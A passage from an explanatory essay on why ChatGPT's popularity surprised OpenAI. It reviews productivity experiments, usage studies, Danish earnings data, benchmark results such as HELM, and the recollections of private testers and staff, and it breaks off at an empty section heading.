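y_it = δ_t + α_i + β·AI_it + γ·X_it + ε_it

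Here y_it is the number of customer problems that agent i resolves per hour in month t. The term δ_t covers whatever affected all agents that month, such as tax season, and α_i covers the agent's usual speed. X_it accounts for how long the agent has been in the job, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. AI_it equals 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before, so β is the change in problems resolved per hour that comes with having it.

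The data covered 3 million chats by 5,172 customer-service agents, 1,636 of whom received the assistant. With it, agents resolved an estimated 0.30 more problems per hour, a 15% increase from 1.97. Their chats became almost four minutes shorter, and customers were about as satisfied as before.

As in the writing trial, the weakest workers gained the most. Output rose by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents, and agents with two months' experience performed as well with the assistant as others did after more than six months without it. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Some of the improvement came from learning, since agents who had used the software still worked faster during outages than they had before they first got it.

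Managers chose who received the assistant first, and they tended to pick agents who were already more productive. The method removes lasting differences between agents, but it would overstate the assistant's effect if managers had picked people who were about to improve anyway. A pilot in August 2020 provides some evidence against this, because the company randomly assigned the assistant to about half of 50 workers and the output of those who received it rose by a similar amount. But the researchers had no data on the pilot's control group, so they compared these workers with all the other agents who lacked the assistant.

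It is also unclear how far the result extends to other kinds of support work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, notes that the software company's chats were relatively long and complex.

GPT-3 was capable enough in 2020 to raise output at a company, but it needed a lot of preparation. The supplier had trained it further on the company's own conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents, and had tuned it to reply with empathy, using a process similar to InstructGPT's. The assistant gave no suggestions on topics where it had too little data. People who used GPT-3 in the Playground had none of this. OpenAI's staff couldn't have read the study before launching ChatGPT, because its first draft is dated April 2023.

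### What people use ChatGPT for

The experiments show that models of this generation could help with selected tasks. The best data on whether ordinary people used them for such tasks come from later years.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is based on OpenAI's own records. Most of the researchers were OpenAI employees, and one, David Deming, is a Harvard economist. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, they randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. The sample covered logged-in adults on free or paid personal plans. Nobody on the team read the messages. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that they had a language model, GPT-5, classify each message, for instance by whether it was related to work or was a request for tutoring.

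Three kinds of request accounted for nearly 80% of messages. Practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring, made up 28.3%, writing 28.1% and looking for information 21.3%. Users who wanted help with writing often supplied text for ChatGPT to edit or translate. Programming made up only 4.2% of messages, and talk about relationships and personal feelings 1.9%.

Most ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, and their share rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, although the number of work messages more than tripled in the same year. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the trend continued for at least another six months. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, may exaggerate the move away from work because it leaves out company accounts and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports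 that, on personal accounts, people at work are more than twice as likely as others to ask for a finished product such as a text or a piece of code.

These requests look like practical tasks, which suggests that people find ChatGPT useful. But they are weak evidence about how useful it was at its launch in November 2022, because the sample starts 18 months later, when better models were already replacing GPT-3.5.

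For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. The oldest of the 202,590 conversations are from December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Writing and technical help dominated early use. In Brazil, writing briefly exceeded 40% of conversations, and conversations in early 2023 were split almost evenly between work and all other uses. By 2025, practical guidance and information had become the dominant uses, and personal use made up more than half of conversations in all four countries.

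So these users started with tasks more than with idle talk, though "writing" can include a comic poem as well as a job application. More seriously, the sample is biased because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited people who did paid online piecework and were still using ChatGPT about three years after its launch. The data therefore exclude anyone who tried the chatbot for fun in December 2022 and never returned.

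### Whether people came back

Chatterji and colleagues also tracked groups of users by when they had signed up. According to *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), an economics blog post about their charts, the earliest users were still the most active, and use had grown over time within every group. If ChatGPT were only a fad, one would expect use to fall. However, a group can send more messages even as many of its members leave, if those who remain send enough. Better models could also explain much of the growth.

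OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports similar figures for newer users. Six months after signing up, they sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. They joined between October 2025 and May 2026, so they never used the original model, and OpenAI didn't report how many had stopped using ChatGPT.

The best clue about repeat use of the original model is that ChatGPT's traffic fell in the summer of 2023 and began rising again around the start of the school year. Futurism recounts that Business Insider considered whether the school holidays explained the fall in queries, and that Bloomberg reported the rise in mid-September. Most people on the free page still had GPT-3.5 then. The rise suggests that ChatGPT was more than a craze, because people don't usually return to a craze after it ends.

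### Schoolwork

That pattern suggests that many of the returning users were students, who may have been using ChatGPT to cheat. Futurism also describes a Rutgers study of 10,000 student prompts, in which researchers concluded that most use was academic because it followed the academic calendar so closely. A Pew survey from January 2025, cited by Sherwood News, found that 26% of teenagers used ChatGPT for schoolwork, twice the share in 2023. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, coursework and paid work each made up roughly a fifth of conversations.

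None of these figures separates cheating from study. Chatterji and colleagues classed 10.2% of messages as requests for tutoring or teaching, but, as noted on the economics blog, a student's request to have an assignment done would more likely fall under writing or technical help. The extent of cheating is therefore unknown and could be large.

ChatGPT is useful to a student who cheats by having it write an essay, at least in the short term. But cheating counts against the assumption that whatever is useful to users is also good for them or for anyone else. An office worker who saves 11 minutes on a press release still produces the press release, whereas the student skips the effort of writing, which is most of the point of a school essay.

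### Confident errors

OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT wrote plausible but wrong answers. In early 2023 Gizmodo told readers not to rely on it for math homework or as a substitute for researched writing. Both experiments largely avoided this problem, because Noy and Zhang's graders judged the quality of the prose without checking facts, and every suggestion in the support study went to a trained agent who could discard it.

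When work depends on facts, someone has to check ChatGPT's answers, which reduces the time saved. In the writing trial, 11 minutes of checking would have eliminated the entire saving. Noy and Zhang therefore expected the benefits to be smaller in real work than in their experiment, but thought the gain in speed was large enough that ChatGPT would often still be worth using.

Someone who asks what a newly prescribed medicine does and can't check the answer may be satisfied with a wrong one and come back with another question the next day. Health was among the most common subjects in the Indian and Brazilian conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, and they stressed that they could not tell whether the answers were accurate. For questions like these, even long-term use is poor evidence that the model helped.

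### Pay and hours

If ChatGPT saved workers a lot of time, their pay or working hours might have changed. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for such changes in Denmark by linking survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including software development, teaching, journalism and customer support. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT's launch.

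The study found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours by December 2024, and it ruled out an average effect larger than 2%. An earlier version had ruled out anything above 1%, according to FlowingData (2025). The result held for people who used chatbots every day and even for those who reported large gains in productivity. Employment of young workers had fallen in the exposed occupations, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than elsewhere.

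The Danish study is the strongest evidence that the benefits were small, but it is consistent with ChatGPT helping on particular tasks. Suppose an employee spends a tenth of the week on the kind of writing that Noy and Zhang tested, and ChatGPT cuts that time by 40%, saving 4% of the week. If the employer passed on half of that saving as higher pay, the raise would be 2%, at the edge of what the study could detect. Employers may pass on much less. Among the chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks, which would leave their recorded hours unchanged.

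The surveys suggest that time savings were modest for most people. Chatbot use was highest in workplaces that encouraged it, supplied their own chatbots and trained people to use them, but even there only 28% of workers used one daily and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Where employers did nothing, about 7% used one daily. People may also overestimate how much time they save, and the official records can't show whether they do.

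Humlum and Vestergaard found changes in work that average pay doesn't reflect. Some workers had taken on new tasks, such as checking what a chatbot had written. Workers who had adopted chatbots were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. But chatbots may not have caused these moves, because ambitious people may be quicker both to try new software and to change jobs.

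### How much was curiosity

No one has published a count of how many of the first million users came back, but the writing trial provides a rough upper limit for one group. Before the trial began, in early 2023, 32% of the participants had used ChatGPT at least once. Two weeks after it, 18% of the comparison group had used ChatGPT at work in the past week. If all of those users had already tried it before the trial, then 56% of the people who had tried it were using it at work in a given week. Some had probably started later, which would make the real share lower.

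These professionals wrote for a living, so they had more to gain than most. Probably well under half of the general public found a regular use for ChatGPT so soon, although students may have been an exception. Most of the first week's surge was therefore curiosity, as it would be for any free new gadget. But within months, a substantial minority had a lasting use for the original model.

ChatGPT helped its users most with short pieces of ordinary prose that they could judge quickly, such as emails, press releases and first drafts. Participants in the trial also reported using it at work to brainstorm, edit, answer customers and write recommendation letters. It helped much less when the answer depended on exact facts or on knowledge of a particular company.

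Altman was right in January 2023 that such technology was not robust, but an unreliable email draft can still be useful if the sender reads it before sending it.

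## What had benchmarks shown about the model?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets researchers compare models. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT hardly differed from OpenAI's earlier models on standard benchmarks, but was "more accessible and usable". If he was right, the chatbot's scores gave little reason to expect a sensation. He gave no figures, but academics tested these models extensively between November 2022 and the spring of 2023. Averaged across tasks, their results support him, although the chat model did much better than its predecessors on some tasks and much worse on others.

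### The Stanford evaluation

The largest comparison came out two weeks before ChatGPT. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) put 30 models from 12 organisations through the same set of tests, called HELM. Until then, the average model had results on only 18% of HELM's main tests, and some prominent models had no test in common.

HELM has 16 core scenarios, each a set of questions representing one use, such as answering exam questions or sorting film reviews. Liang and colleagues measured accuracy on each, and where possible six other things:

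- calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right)
- robustness to changes such as typing errors
- fairness, for example towards speakers of different dialects
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

Another 26 scenarios tested particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and disinformation.

OpenAI's best entry was text-davinci-002, the GPT-3.5 model that developers had been renting since March. To compare models across scenarios, HELM uses a win rate. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes it as an average over scenarios, which for S scenarios and M models comes to

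win rate of a model = (1/S) × Σ (number of models it beats in the scenario) / (M − 1)

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ranked first on accuracy, winning more than 90% of its comparisons with other models, and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia came second. OpenAI's model also ranked first on robustness and fairness, and it was the most accurate in all nine question-answering scenarios. Its lead was very large on several of the additional tests.

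| Test | text-davinci-002 | Best model from another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 62.0% | 36.2% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 35.0% | 16% at most |
| Artificial reasoning puzzles in plain language | 65.1% | 29.4% |
| Questions designed to reveal social bias (BBQ) | 89.5% | 48.4% |
| Deciding whether a paper belongs in a systematic review (RAFT) | 40.8% | 97.5% |

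OpenAI's own code-davinci-002 did even better on the mathematics problems, at 52.1%, and on the puzzles, at 72.7%.

The original GPT-3 was among the 30 models and lagged far behind on the first four tests in the table. So the benchmarks do show a big improvement between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. But OpenAI had released text-davinci-002 more than eight months before ChatGPT, and the public had barely noticed it.

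In November 2022, HELM ranked an OpenAI model as the most accurate of 30, though Google's best models were missing because the researchers had no access to them. But the ranking used win rates, which only show which model did better, and the best model may still be too poor to use. On detecting toxic comments, for instance, one of the most accurate models scored 50.1%, about the same as guessing. The last row of the table shows that the overall winner did badly on a task that several other models had almost mastered. These results also didn't indicate whether a teacher or an accountant would want to use the model.

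### Tests of the chat model

HELM's first edition appeared too early to include text-davinci-003 or ChatGPT. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared six OpenAI models on 21 data sets covering nine kinds of language task. It used gpt-3.5-turbo to represent ChatGPT. OpenAI offered that version to developers from March 2023, and it may differ from the November 2022 model.

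The table shows their results on one data set for each kind of task, averaged over three prompts without worked examples. Each score is either the percentage of correct answers or F1, a percentage measure that gives partial credit.

| Task | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the opinion of a laptop's features | 86 | 84 | 86 |
| Judging whether a film review is favourable | 92 | 92 | 91 |
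| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD 1.1) | 79 | 67 | 55 |
| Finding names in a text | 55 | 50 | 43 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 53 | 64 | 69 |
| Deciding whether two questions mean the same | 63 | 81 | 79 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 61 | 62 | 66 |
| Identifying how people and organisations are related | 12 | 20 | 15 |
| Labelling each word's part of speech | 71 | 75 | no usable answers |

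The three models average 63, 65 and 63 over the first eight rows. Averaging such unlike scores is crude, but the results differ about as little as Schulman's remark suggests. If the missing result in the last row counted as zero, the chat model would come last.

The average combines large gains on some tasks with large losses on others. The chat model was 16 points better than text-davinci-002 at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and 23 points worse at answering questions about a passage. Some of the smaller differences mean little, because Ye and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on at most 1,000 questions per data set. On the passage questions, scores varied by about 10 points depending on the prompt.

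Part of the chat model's poor result on passages comes from the scoring. F1 combines precision, the share of the words in an answer that are right, with recall, the share of the right words that the answer contains:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the question is who discovered radium and the expected answer is "Marie Curie". A model that replies "Marie Curie discovered radium in 1898" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 2/6, so its F1 is 50%. Under exact match, a stricter rule, it scores zero. Most people would be happy with either answer, and many would prefer the full sentence.

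Ye and colleagues noticed this problem. The chat model tended to answer in sentences, which often contained the right answer, but its exact-match score was only 28%. With three worked examples in the prompt, it switched to short answers and its score rose to 64%. Text-davinci-003 scored 78% under the same conditions, so the scoring rule does not explain the whole gap. The examples also let the chat model label parts of speech, but it scored 77% to text-davinci-003's 84%.

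The base model did even better with the same help. On a second set of passage questions (SQuAD 2.0), code-davinci-002, which Ye and colleagues describe as the base of the GPT-3.5 series, scored 93% with three examples, while the chat model scored 80%. They tested the base model on only 100 questions, but the gap is too large to be luck. A developer who knew how to write such prompts could have got better results on this task from code-davinci-002, released in March 2022, than from the chat model.

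OpenAI had seen similar losses before, when it tuned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that the tuning lowered the model's scores on answering questions about a passage and on translating French to English. They called this an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on some tasks in return for a model that better follows users' wishes. Mixing some of the original training text into the tuning reduced the losses but did not remove them all.

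ChatGPT also had mixed results in other early tests. *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 20 data sets without giving it worked examples. ChatGPT did well on tasks that need reasoning, such as arithmetic, but had trouble with sequence tagging, which involves labeling the words of a text one by one.

ChatGPT compared worst with specialised systems. *ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none* (Kocoń et al., 2023) tested it on 25 tasks against the best existing model for each. ChatGPT did worse on all 25, averaging 56.5% against 73.7% for the best models. Eight of the tasks involved judging emotions, which is highly subjective, and without them the gap narrowed to 69.7% against 80%.

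Tens of millions of people were already using ChatGPT when that result came out in February 2023. The comparison fairly tested whether ChatGPT had advanced the state of the art on any one task. But to match the specialists' average, a user would have had to find and run the right model for each of the 25 tasks, while ChatGPT did them all tolerably well on one web page.

### How a benchmark leaves out usefulness

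One of HELM's exam questions asks for the name of the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The choices are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. Following this question through the test shows where the test fails to capture the differences that matter to users.

First, a researcher writes the prompt. HELM's prompt begins with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about anatomy, followed by five example questions with their answers, the new question with its four choices, and the word "Answer". Liang and colleagues deliberately kept their prompts simple and did not adapt them to each model. Ye and colleagues picked the three prompts that worked best for each data set. Both approaches give the model far more guidance than a member of the public would think to provide.

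Without that guidance, a model may not give an answer at all. When Ye and colleagues removed the word "Answer" from the end of GPT-3's prompts, the share of usable replies fell sharply on most of the data sets, sometimes to zero. Liang and colleagues found that Meta's OPT model chose the right ending for a text 79.1% of the time when each option had its own prompt. When all the options appeared in one prompt, as in an exam, the same model, with the same knowledge, was right only 30.2% of the time, little better than chance.

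OpenAI had tuned its models largely so that people would not need to write good prompts. Giving every model good prompts in a benchmark is a reasonable way to find out what each can do, but it removes much of the advantage that the tuned models have in ordinary use.

The model then gets one reply, which HELM limits to a single token (a word or part of a word) for this kind of question, so it can only name a letter. It can't ask what the person meant, and nobody tells it if the answer is wrong. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT "more readily infers intent" and that users could get what they wanted by going back and forth. HELM's prompts left little intent to infer, and the test allowed no further exchange after the first reply.

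Next, a program compares the reply with the answer key. This is easy for a question about homeostasis, but a delicate email to a client has no answer key. News summaries do have reference texts, yet Liang and colleagues found that the usual automatic scores largely failed to reflect differences in quality that they had observed between models.

Finally, researchers average the scores over many tasks, so what the average measures depends on which tasks they choose. Of HELM's 16 core scenarios, nine involve answering questions and three involve sorting texts into categories. Only the two on summarising news call for more than a short answer. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that answering questions and sorting texts made up about 18% of what customers asked OpenAI's models to do, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

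Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether this mismatch mattered. They tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two large collections of public benchmark tasks rewritten as instructions. People then compared each version with InstructGPT on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. So by March 2022, OpenAI's researchers had good evidence that tuning a model on benchmark tasks prepared it poorly for what customers wanted.

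The Stanford researchers knew about the gap too. They listed user experience among the things HELM lacked, along with new uses such as writing advertisements, stories and emails, for which start-ups were already selling tools. Within months, Noy and Zhang's trial showed that ChatGPT helped with this sort of writing. Years later, HELM-lite, a smaller version, still had the gap. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) lists its ten scenarios, which cover subjects such as law, medicine, translation and mathematics but no emails or advertisements.

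Benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability. The model may have memorised the answers if the test questions were in its training data, which Liang and colleagues often could not check. But inflated scores would not explain why benchmarks did so little to predict ChatGPT's popularity.

### An example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a benchmark score can stay flat while a model becomes far more useful.

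Suppose two models, Old and New, have the same base. Once they understand a request, both of them get it right 80% of the time. A benchmark's prompts always make the request clear, so both score 80%. Ordinary users write less carefully. Old understands what they want only 30% of the time, because it often just continues their text, while New understands 90% of the time. The chance of success on the first try is

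chance of understanding × chance of being right once it understands

For Old that is 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%, and for New it is 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%. Old's users give up after one try, but New's users can also reply with a correction. If one correction fixes half of the failures, New's success rate rises to 86%.

Suppose the task takes 10 minutes by hand. Writing the request and checking the result takes 2 minutes with Old and an average of 3 minutes with New, because of the corrections. The time a user can expect to save is the success rate times 10 minutes, minus the time spent on the attempt.

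| Invented figures | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 80% | 80% |
| Ordinary requests understood | 30% | 90% |
| Success on the first try | 24% | 72% |
| Success after one correction | no second try | 86% |
| Minutes saved on a 10-minute task | 0.4 | 5.6 |

New saves 14 times as much time as Old. Few people would bother to open a web page to save 24 seconds, but many would do it to save more than five minutes. So a change that doesn't show up on the benchmark could turn a model that people ignore into one they use every day.

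The figures for OpenAI's models are unknown, and the difference between ChatGPT and text-davinci-002 was probably smaller than in the example, since text-davinci-002 could already follow instructions. The example also assumes that users notice wrong answers, but they often don't when the question is factual. Still, Scale AI's small test on Yelp reviews showed the same pattern, with text-davinci-003 beating text-davinci-002 only when the prompts contained no worked examples.

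*Introducing GPT-5*, which OpenAI published later, reports that GPT-5 beats its predecessors on benchmarks but says the most important improvement is that it is "more useful for real-world queries".

### What the raters' preferences could have predicted

One of OpenAI's own measures did improve sharply. Ouyang and colleagues' raters had preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. The prompts came from real customers, none of whom had contributed to the training data.

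Raters who had taken no part in the training had similar preferences to those who had, and InstructGPT also won on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. To give GPT-3 a fair chance, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put in front of its prompts. Even with the best they found, GPT-3 lost most of the comparisons. On tasks where it should have used only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

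Ouyang and colleagues concluded that this kind of tuning improved the models' helpfulness to customers more than making them a hundred times larger did. Their study came much closer to measuring usefulness than anything in HELM. Someone who took it seriously could have predicted that people unskilled at writing prompts would get much more out of a tuned model than out of GPT-3.

It would have been much harder to predict how many such people there were. Raters can strongly prefer one of two models even if neither is worth using. Ouyang and colleagues also had raters score answers from 1 to 7, but the raters were paid to read the answers, so a high score didn't mean that anyone would have sought them out. And ChatGPT's success depended on people who had never heard of OpenAI, while the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom had joined through a waiting list that began with the company's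 own employees.

A forecast of regular users has to multiply at least three quantities:

regular users = people who hear about it × share who try it × share who keep using it

The raters' preferences are mainly evidence about the last of these, whereas a forecast of first-week sign-ups depends almost entirely on the first two. Quality also affects those two, because people share good answers with their friends, but nobody had a way to predict from an 85% preference how many screenshots people would share.

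The timing is also evidence against using raters' preferences to predict mass demand. Raters already strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 when OpenAI made it the API's default model in January 2022, but no rush of a million users followed in the ten months before ChatGPT.

Schulman and Leike were among the researchers who published that result, so they knew about it long before the launch, yet ChatGPT's popularity surprised them both.

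## What had staff and private testers learned from using it?

OpenAI's employees had used the chatbot for months before the launch, and the company had also given it to people outside and watched what they did with it, so it did not have to rely on benchmarks and paid raters. Most of the staff still expected a small audience, even though watching people use a product is usually a good way to find out whether they want it.

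### The private test

OpenAI let outsiders try early versions of the chatbot for a few months, mostly to find problems. Yao's *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (2023) recounts a talk in which Brockman said the company wanted to avoid a public-relations disaster like Tay, a racist chatbot that Microsoft withdrew soon after releasing it. Schulman told Heaven that his biggest concern was the model's tendency to make things up. Before the launch, his team ran what he called limited evaluations, which suggested that the model was a bit more factual and safe than other models.

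None of these accounts presents the test as a way to estimate demand. But the team noticed how the testers responded, and its members have described their responses several times, including in Schulman's interview with Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley.

| Who recalled it | When | Testers | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, to Kahn | January 2023 | no number given | They did not take to it as OpenAI had hoped, and were unsure what to talk to it about |
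| Schulman and Fedus, to Heaven | March 2023 | no number given | Positive impressions, and some confidence that people might enjoy it |
| Schulman, to Manke | 2023 | 30 or 40 friends and relatives | They "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it" |
| Fedus and Kim, to The Verge | December 2024 | about 50 friends and relatives | About 10% used it every day, and two people used it nearly all day |
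| Brockman, to Stratechery | September 2026 | about 200 | OpenAI had to pay them to use it |

Brockman makes the test sound like a failure, while Schulman and Fedus make it sound like a modest success. Both descriptions could be true of the same testers. People who try a friend's chatbot will usually say something nice about it, whether or not they use it again. Schulman's remark to Manke fits both accounts, since people can like a product without finding much use for it.

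According to The Verge, OpenAI had also gotten almost no reaction when it demonstrated a chatbot earlier in 2022 at Build, Microsoft's conference for software developers.

### Five daily users out of fifty

The figure of 10% is only Fedus's rough recollection. If it is right, about five of the 50 testers used the chatbot every day. In so small a group, luck could easily have added or removed a few enthusiasts. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a share p in a random sample of n people, it runs between the two values of

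(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.10 and n = 50, the result is 4% to 21%. If OpenAI had only 30 testers, the lower of Schulman's numbers, the same 10% gives 3% to 26%.

But the testers were friends and relatives of people at an AI company, so they probably knew more about technology than most of the public. Turley also emailed each of them daily to check in, which must have reminded some of them to use ChatGPT. For both reasons, the share among strangers could have been lower than 4%.

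But even 4% would have been worth having, because ChatGPT was a free web page that anyone could try in a minute. The table shows how many daily users the test result implies for different numbers of people trying it.

| People who try it | Daily users at 4% | At 10% | At 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (top of most staff guesses) | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,500 |
| 1 million | 40,000 | 100,000 | 210,000 |
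| 30 million | 1.2 million | 3 million | 6.3 million |

Someone who predicted 50,000 visitors would have expected about 10,000 regular users at most. With a million visitors, the low estimate for daily users is almost as high as most employees' guesses for total users.

The test may have given a roughly accurate picture of how many people would keep using ChatGPT. After two months, the New York Times' figures came to about one visit a day for every six users. Some people visit several times a day, so the share of users who came on a typical day was probably below 17%, and the share who came every day was lower still, which is compatible with the test. OpenAI could not learn from the test how many people would try ChatGPT without an invitation, because it had chosen the testers itself.

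### The two founders

Kim told The Verge about two friends, both company founders, who were on the chatbot from the start of their working day, "basically for 12 to 16 hours". She was probably speaking loosely, and they may just have kept it open while they worked. Taken literally, the two used it for a combined 24 to 32 hours a day. That averages about half an hour each across 50 testers, although most of the 50 did not use it every day.

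So the impression depends heavily on how one summarises the test. The typical tester was lukewarm, and that is the reaction Brockman and Schulman remembered in 2023. But a free product that reaches enough people can do very well even if only one person in 25 can't work without it. To find out whether many more people were like the two founders in the test, OpenAI would have had to ask what those two were using it for all day. The team doesn't describe this in any of its accounts.

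Brockman told Stratechery in 2026 that "if you really dug in", there had been some signs of product-market fit, meaning that people want a product enough to keep using it. He said it didn't look that way from further away. The Verge reports that the team later saw the daily users as a sign of staying power.

That reading benefits from hindsight. Many failed products have had a couple of devoted fans among their makers' friends, and the Wilson interval for two people in 50 runs from 1% to 13%. OpenAI also had little to compare the figures with because it had never built a consumer app, as Brockman said in the talk that Yao reported. By 2025 the company had a clearer idea of what to look for. Turley said on OpenAI's podcast that it cares about long-term retention, because someone still coming back after three months must be getting something of value.

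### Ten hard questions

The night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, gave the model ten difficult questions. Mark Chen, now the company's chief research officer, recalled on the same podcast that Sutskever found perhaps five of the answers acceptable, and that OpenAI had to decide that night whether to launch.

Sutskever later confirmed his low opinion, telling MIT Technology Review in October 2023 that he had expected people to find ChatGPT boring. According to Best of AI's *OpenAI cofounder surprised by ChatGPT's massive success* (2023), he had not thought it was very good because it gave wrong answers, and he came to believe that people liked it for its convenience rather than its accuracy.

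Ten questions are too few to measure accuracy precisely. With five right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 24% to 76%. But a thousand questions of the same kind would not have predicted demand any better, because people don't mainly need a chatbot for the hardest questions a leading AI researcher can think of. The professionals in Noy and Zhang's trial saved time on tasks that required no difficult facts.

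An answer's value also depends on what the person could have done without it. Sutskever knew enough to grade the answers, so even the five acceptable ones probably taught him little. Someone who could have answered only one of the ten questions would have gained four good answers, if they could tell which ones to trust.

That condition matters a great deal. Let P be the chance that an answer is right, S the minutes a right answer saves, H the minutes a wrong one costs later, and C the minutes spent asking and checking. On average, a question saves

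P × S − (1 − P) × H − C

minutes. Suppose the chatbot is right half the time, a right answer saves 20 minutes, and asking and checking takes 3. If users spot every wrong answer at once, H is zero and they gain 7 minutes per question. If they believe the wrong answers, and each one causes 30 minutes of trouble, they lose 8. (These numbers are invented.) With exactly the same score on Sutskever's test, the chatbot can therefore be a help to one person and a nuisance to another.

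An expert's test can find errors that a novice would miss, so Sutskever's result was a fair warning about reliability. But it was a poor basis for predicting that users would be bored, because errors don't bore people who can't see them, and people who only want a first draft may not care. According to Mollman's *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever said in the October 2023 interview that ChatGPT had given people a glimpse of what was possible, even if it later disappointed them with incorrect results.

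On the podcast, Turley objected to the idea of a pass mark. He called usefulness a "big spectrum", with no single level of capability at which a model becomes useful for everyone.

### Familiarity and the better model

OpenAI's employees have given two explanations for their low expectations. One is that they had grown used to the technology. Some had known ChatGPT's base model for most of a year. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that she and her colleagues worked on the models so much that they forgot how surprising the models could be to outsiders. Chen drew the same lesson from the story of the ten questions, saying that people who build a model quickly adapt to its abilities and then find it hard to imagine seeing it for the first time.

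The other explanation is that staff were comparing the model with GPT-4, which had already been trained by August. Brockman recalled that GPT-4 could give a sensible reply to almost any question and got the top mark on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. Altman told Stratechery that once everyone had got used to GPT-4, they no longer thought GPT-3.5 was very good. Brockman said this happens with every new model: "All we see is just flaws in the previous one." Schulman told Manke that nobody at OpenAI was very excited about ChatGPT because they already had a much smarter model.

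Researchers have studied both effects in other settings. In 1989, the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber introduced the term "curse of knowledge" for people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when they predict what less informed people will do. In an experiment for her 1990 Stanford dissertation, the psychologist Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while listeners tried to name them. The tappers expected the listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120. The tappers heard the tune in their heads as they tapped and could not imagine hearing only the knocks.

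People at OpenAI knew how to write prompts, so they could easily underestimate how much trouble prompts gave everyone else. To someone who already gets good answers from GPT-3.5 in the Playground, a chat page that needs less prompting looks like a small convenience. The curse of knowledge fits this misjudgment better than it fits the employees' failure to expect the public's enthusiasm. It explains that failure only loosely, because Newton's tappers erred in the other direction and expected too much of their listeners. Both groups did fail to imagine a mind without their own experience.

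The comparison with GPT-4 resembles an idea in Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory of 1979, that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily, roughly twice as heavily by later estimates. Suppose the best chatbot most people had met deserved a score of 20, GPT-3.5 deserved 60 and GPT-4 deserved 80. A member of the public would see GPT-3.5 as a gain of 40, while an OpenAI employee used to GPT-4 would see it as a loss of 20, which would feel as large as a gain of 40. The theory is about choices between risky options, so this is only an analogy, but it shows how people who agree on how good a product is can still react to it in opposite ways.

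The reaction of other AI researchers suggests that familiarity and GPT-4 did more than expertise to make OpenAI underestimate the model. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, and The Verge reports that it was soon the only thing anyone there could talk about. The researchers there knew as well as Sutskever did that language models make things up, but most of them had presumably never used GPT-4.

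The employees' standards did not change much when the public disagreed with them. Futurism noted in 2023 that Altman had called ChatGPT a "terrible product" even after its success. The employees were right that GPT-3.5 was much worse than GPT-4. Brockman had been certain that GPT-4 would change the world, so he did expect a model to win over the public at some point, but he didn't expect GPT-3.5 to be good enough.

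### Why the outsiders were lukewarm too

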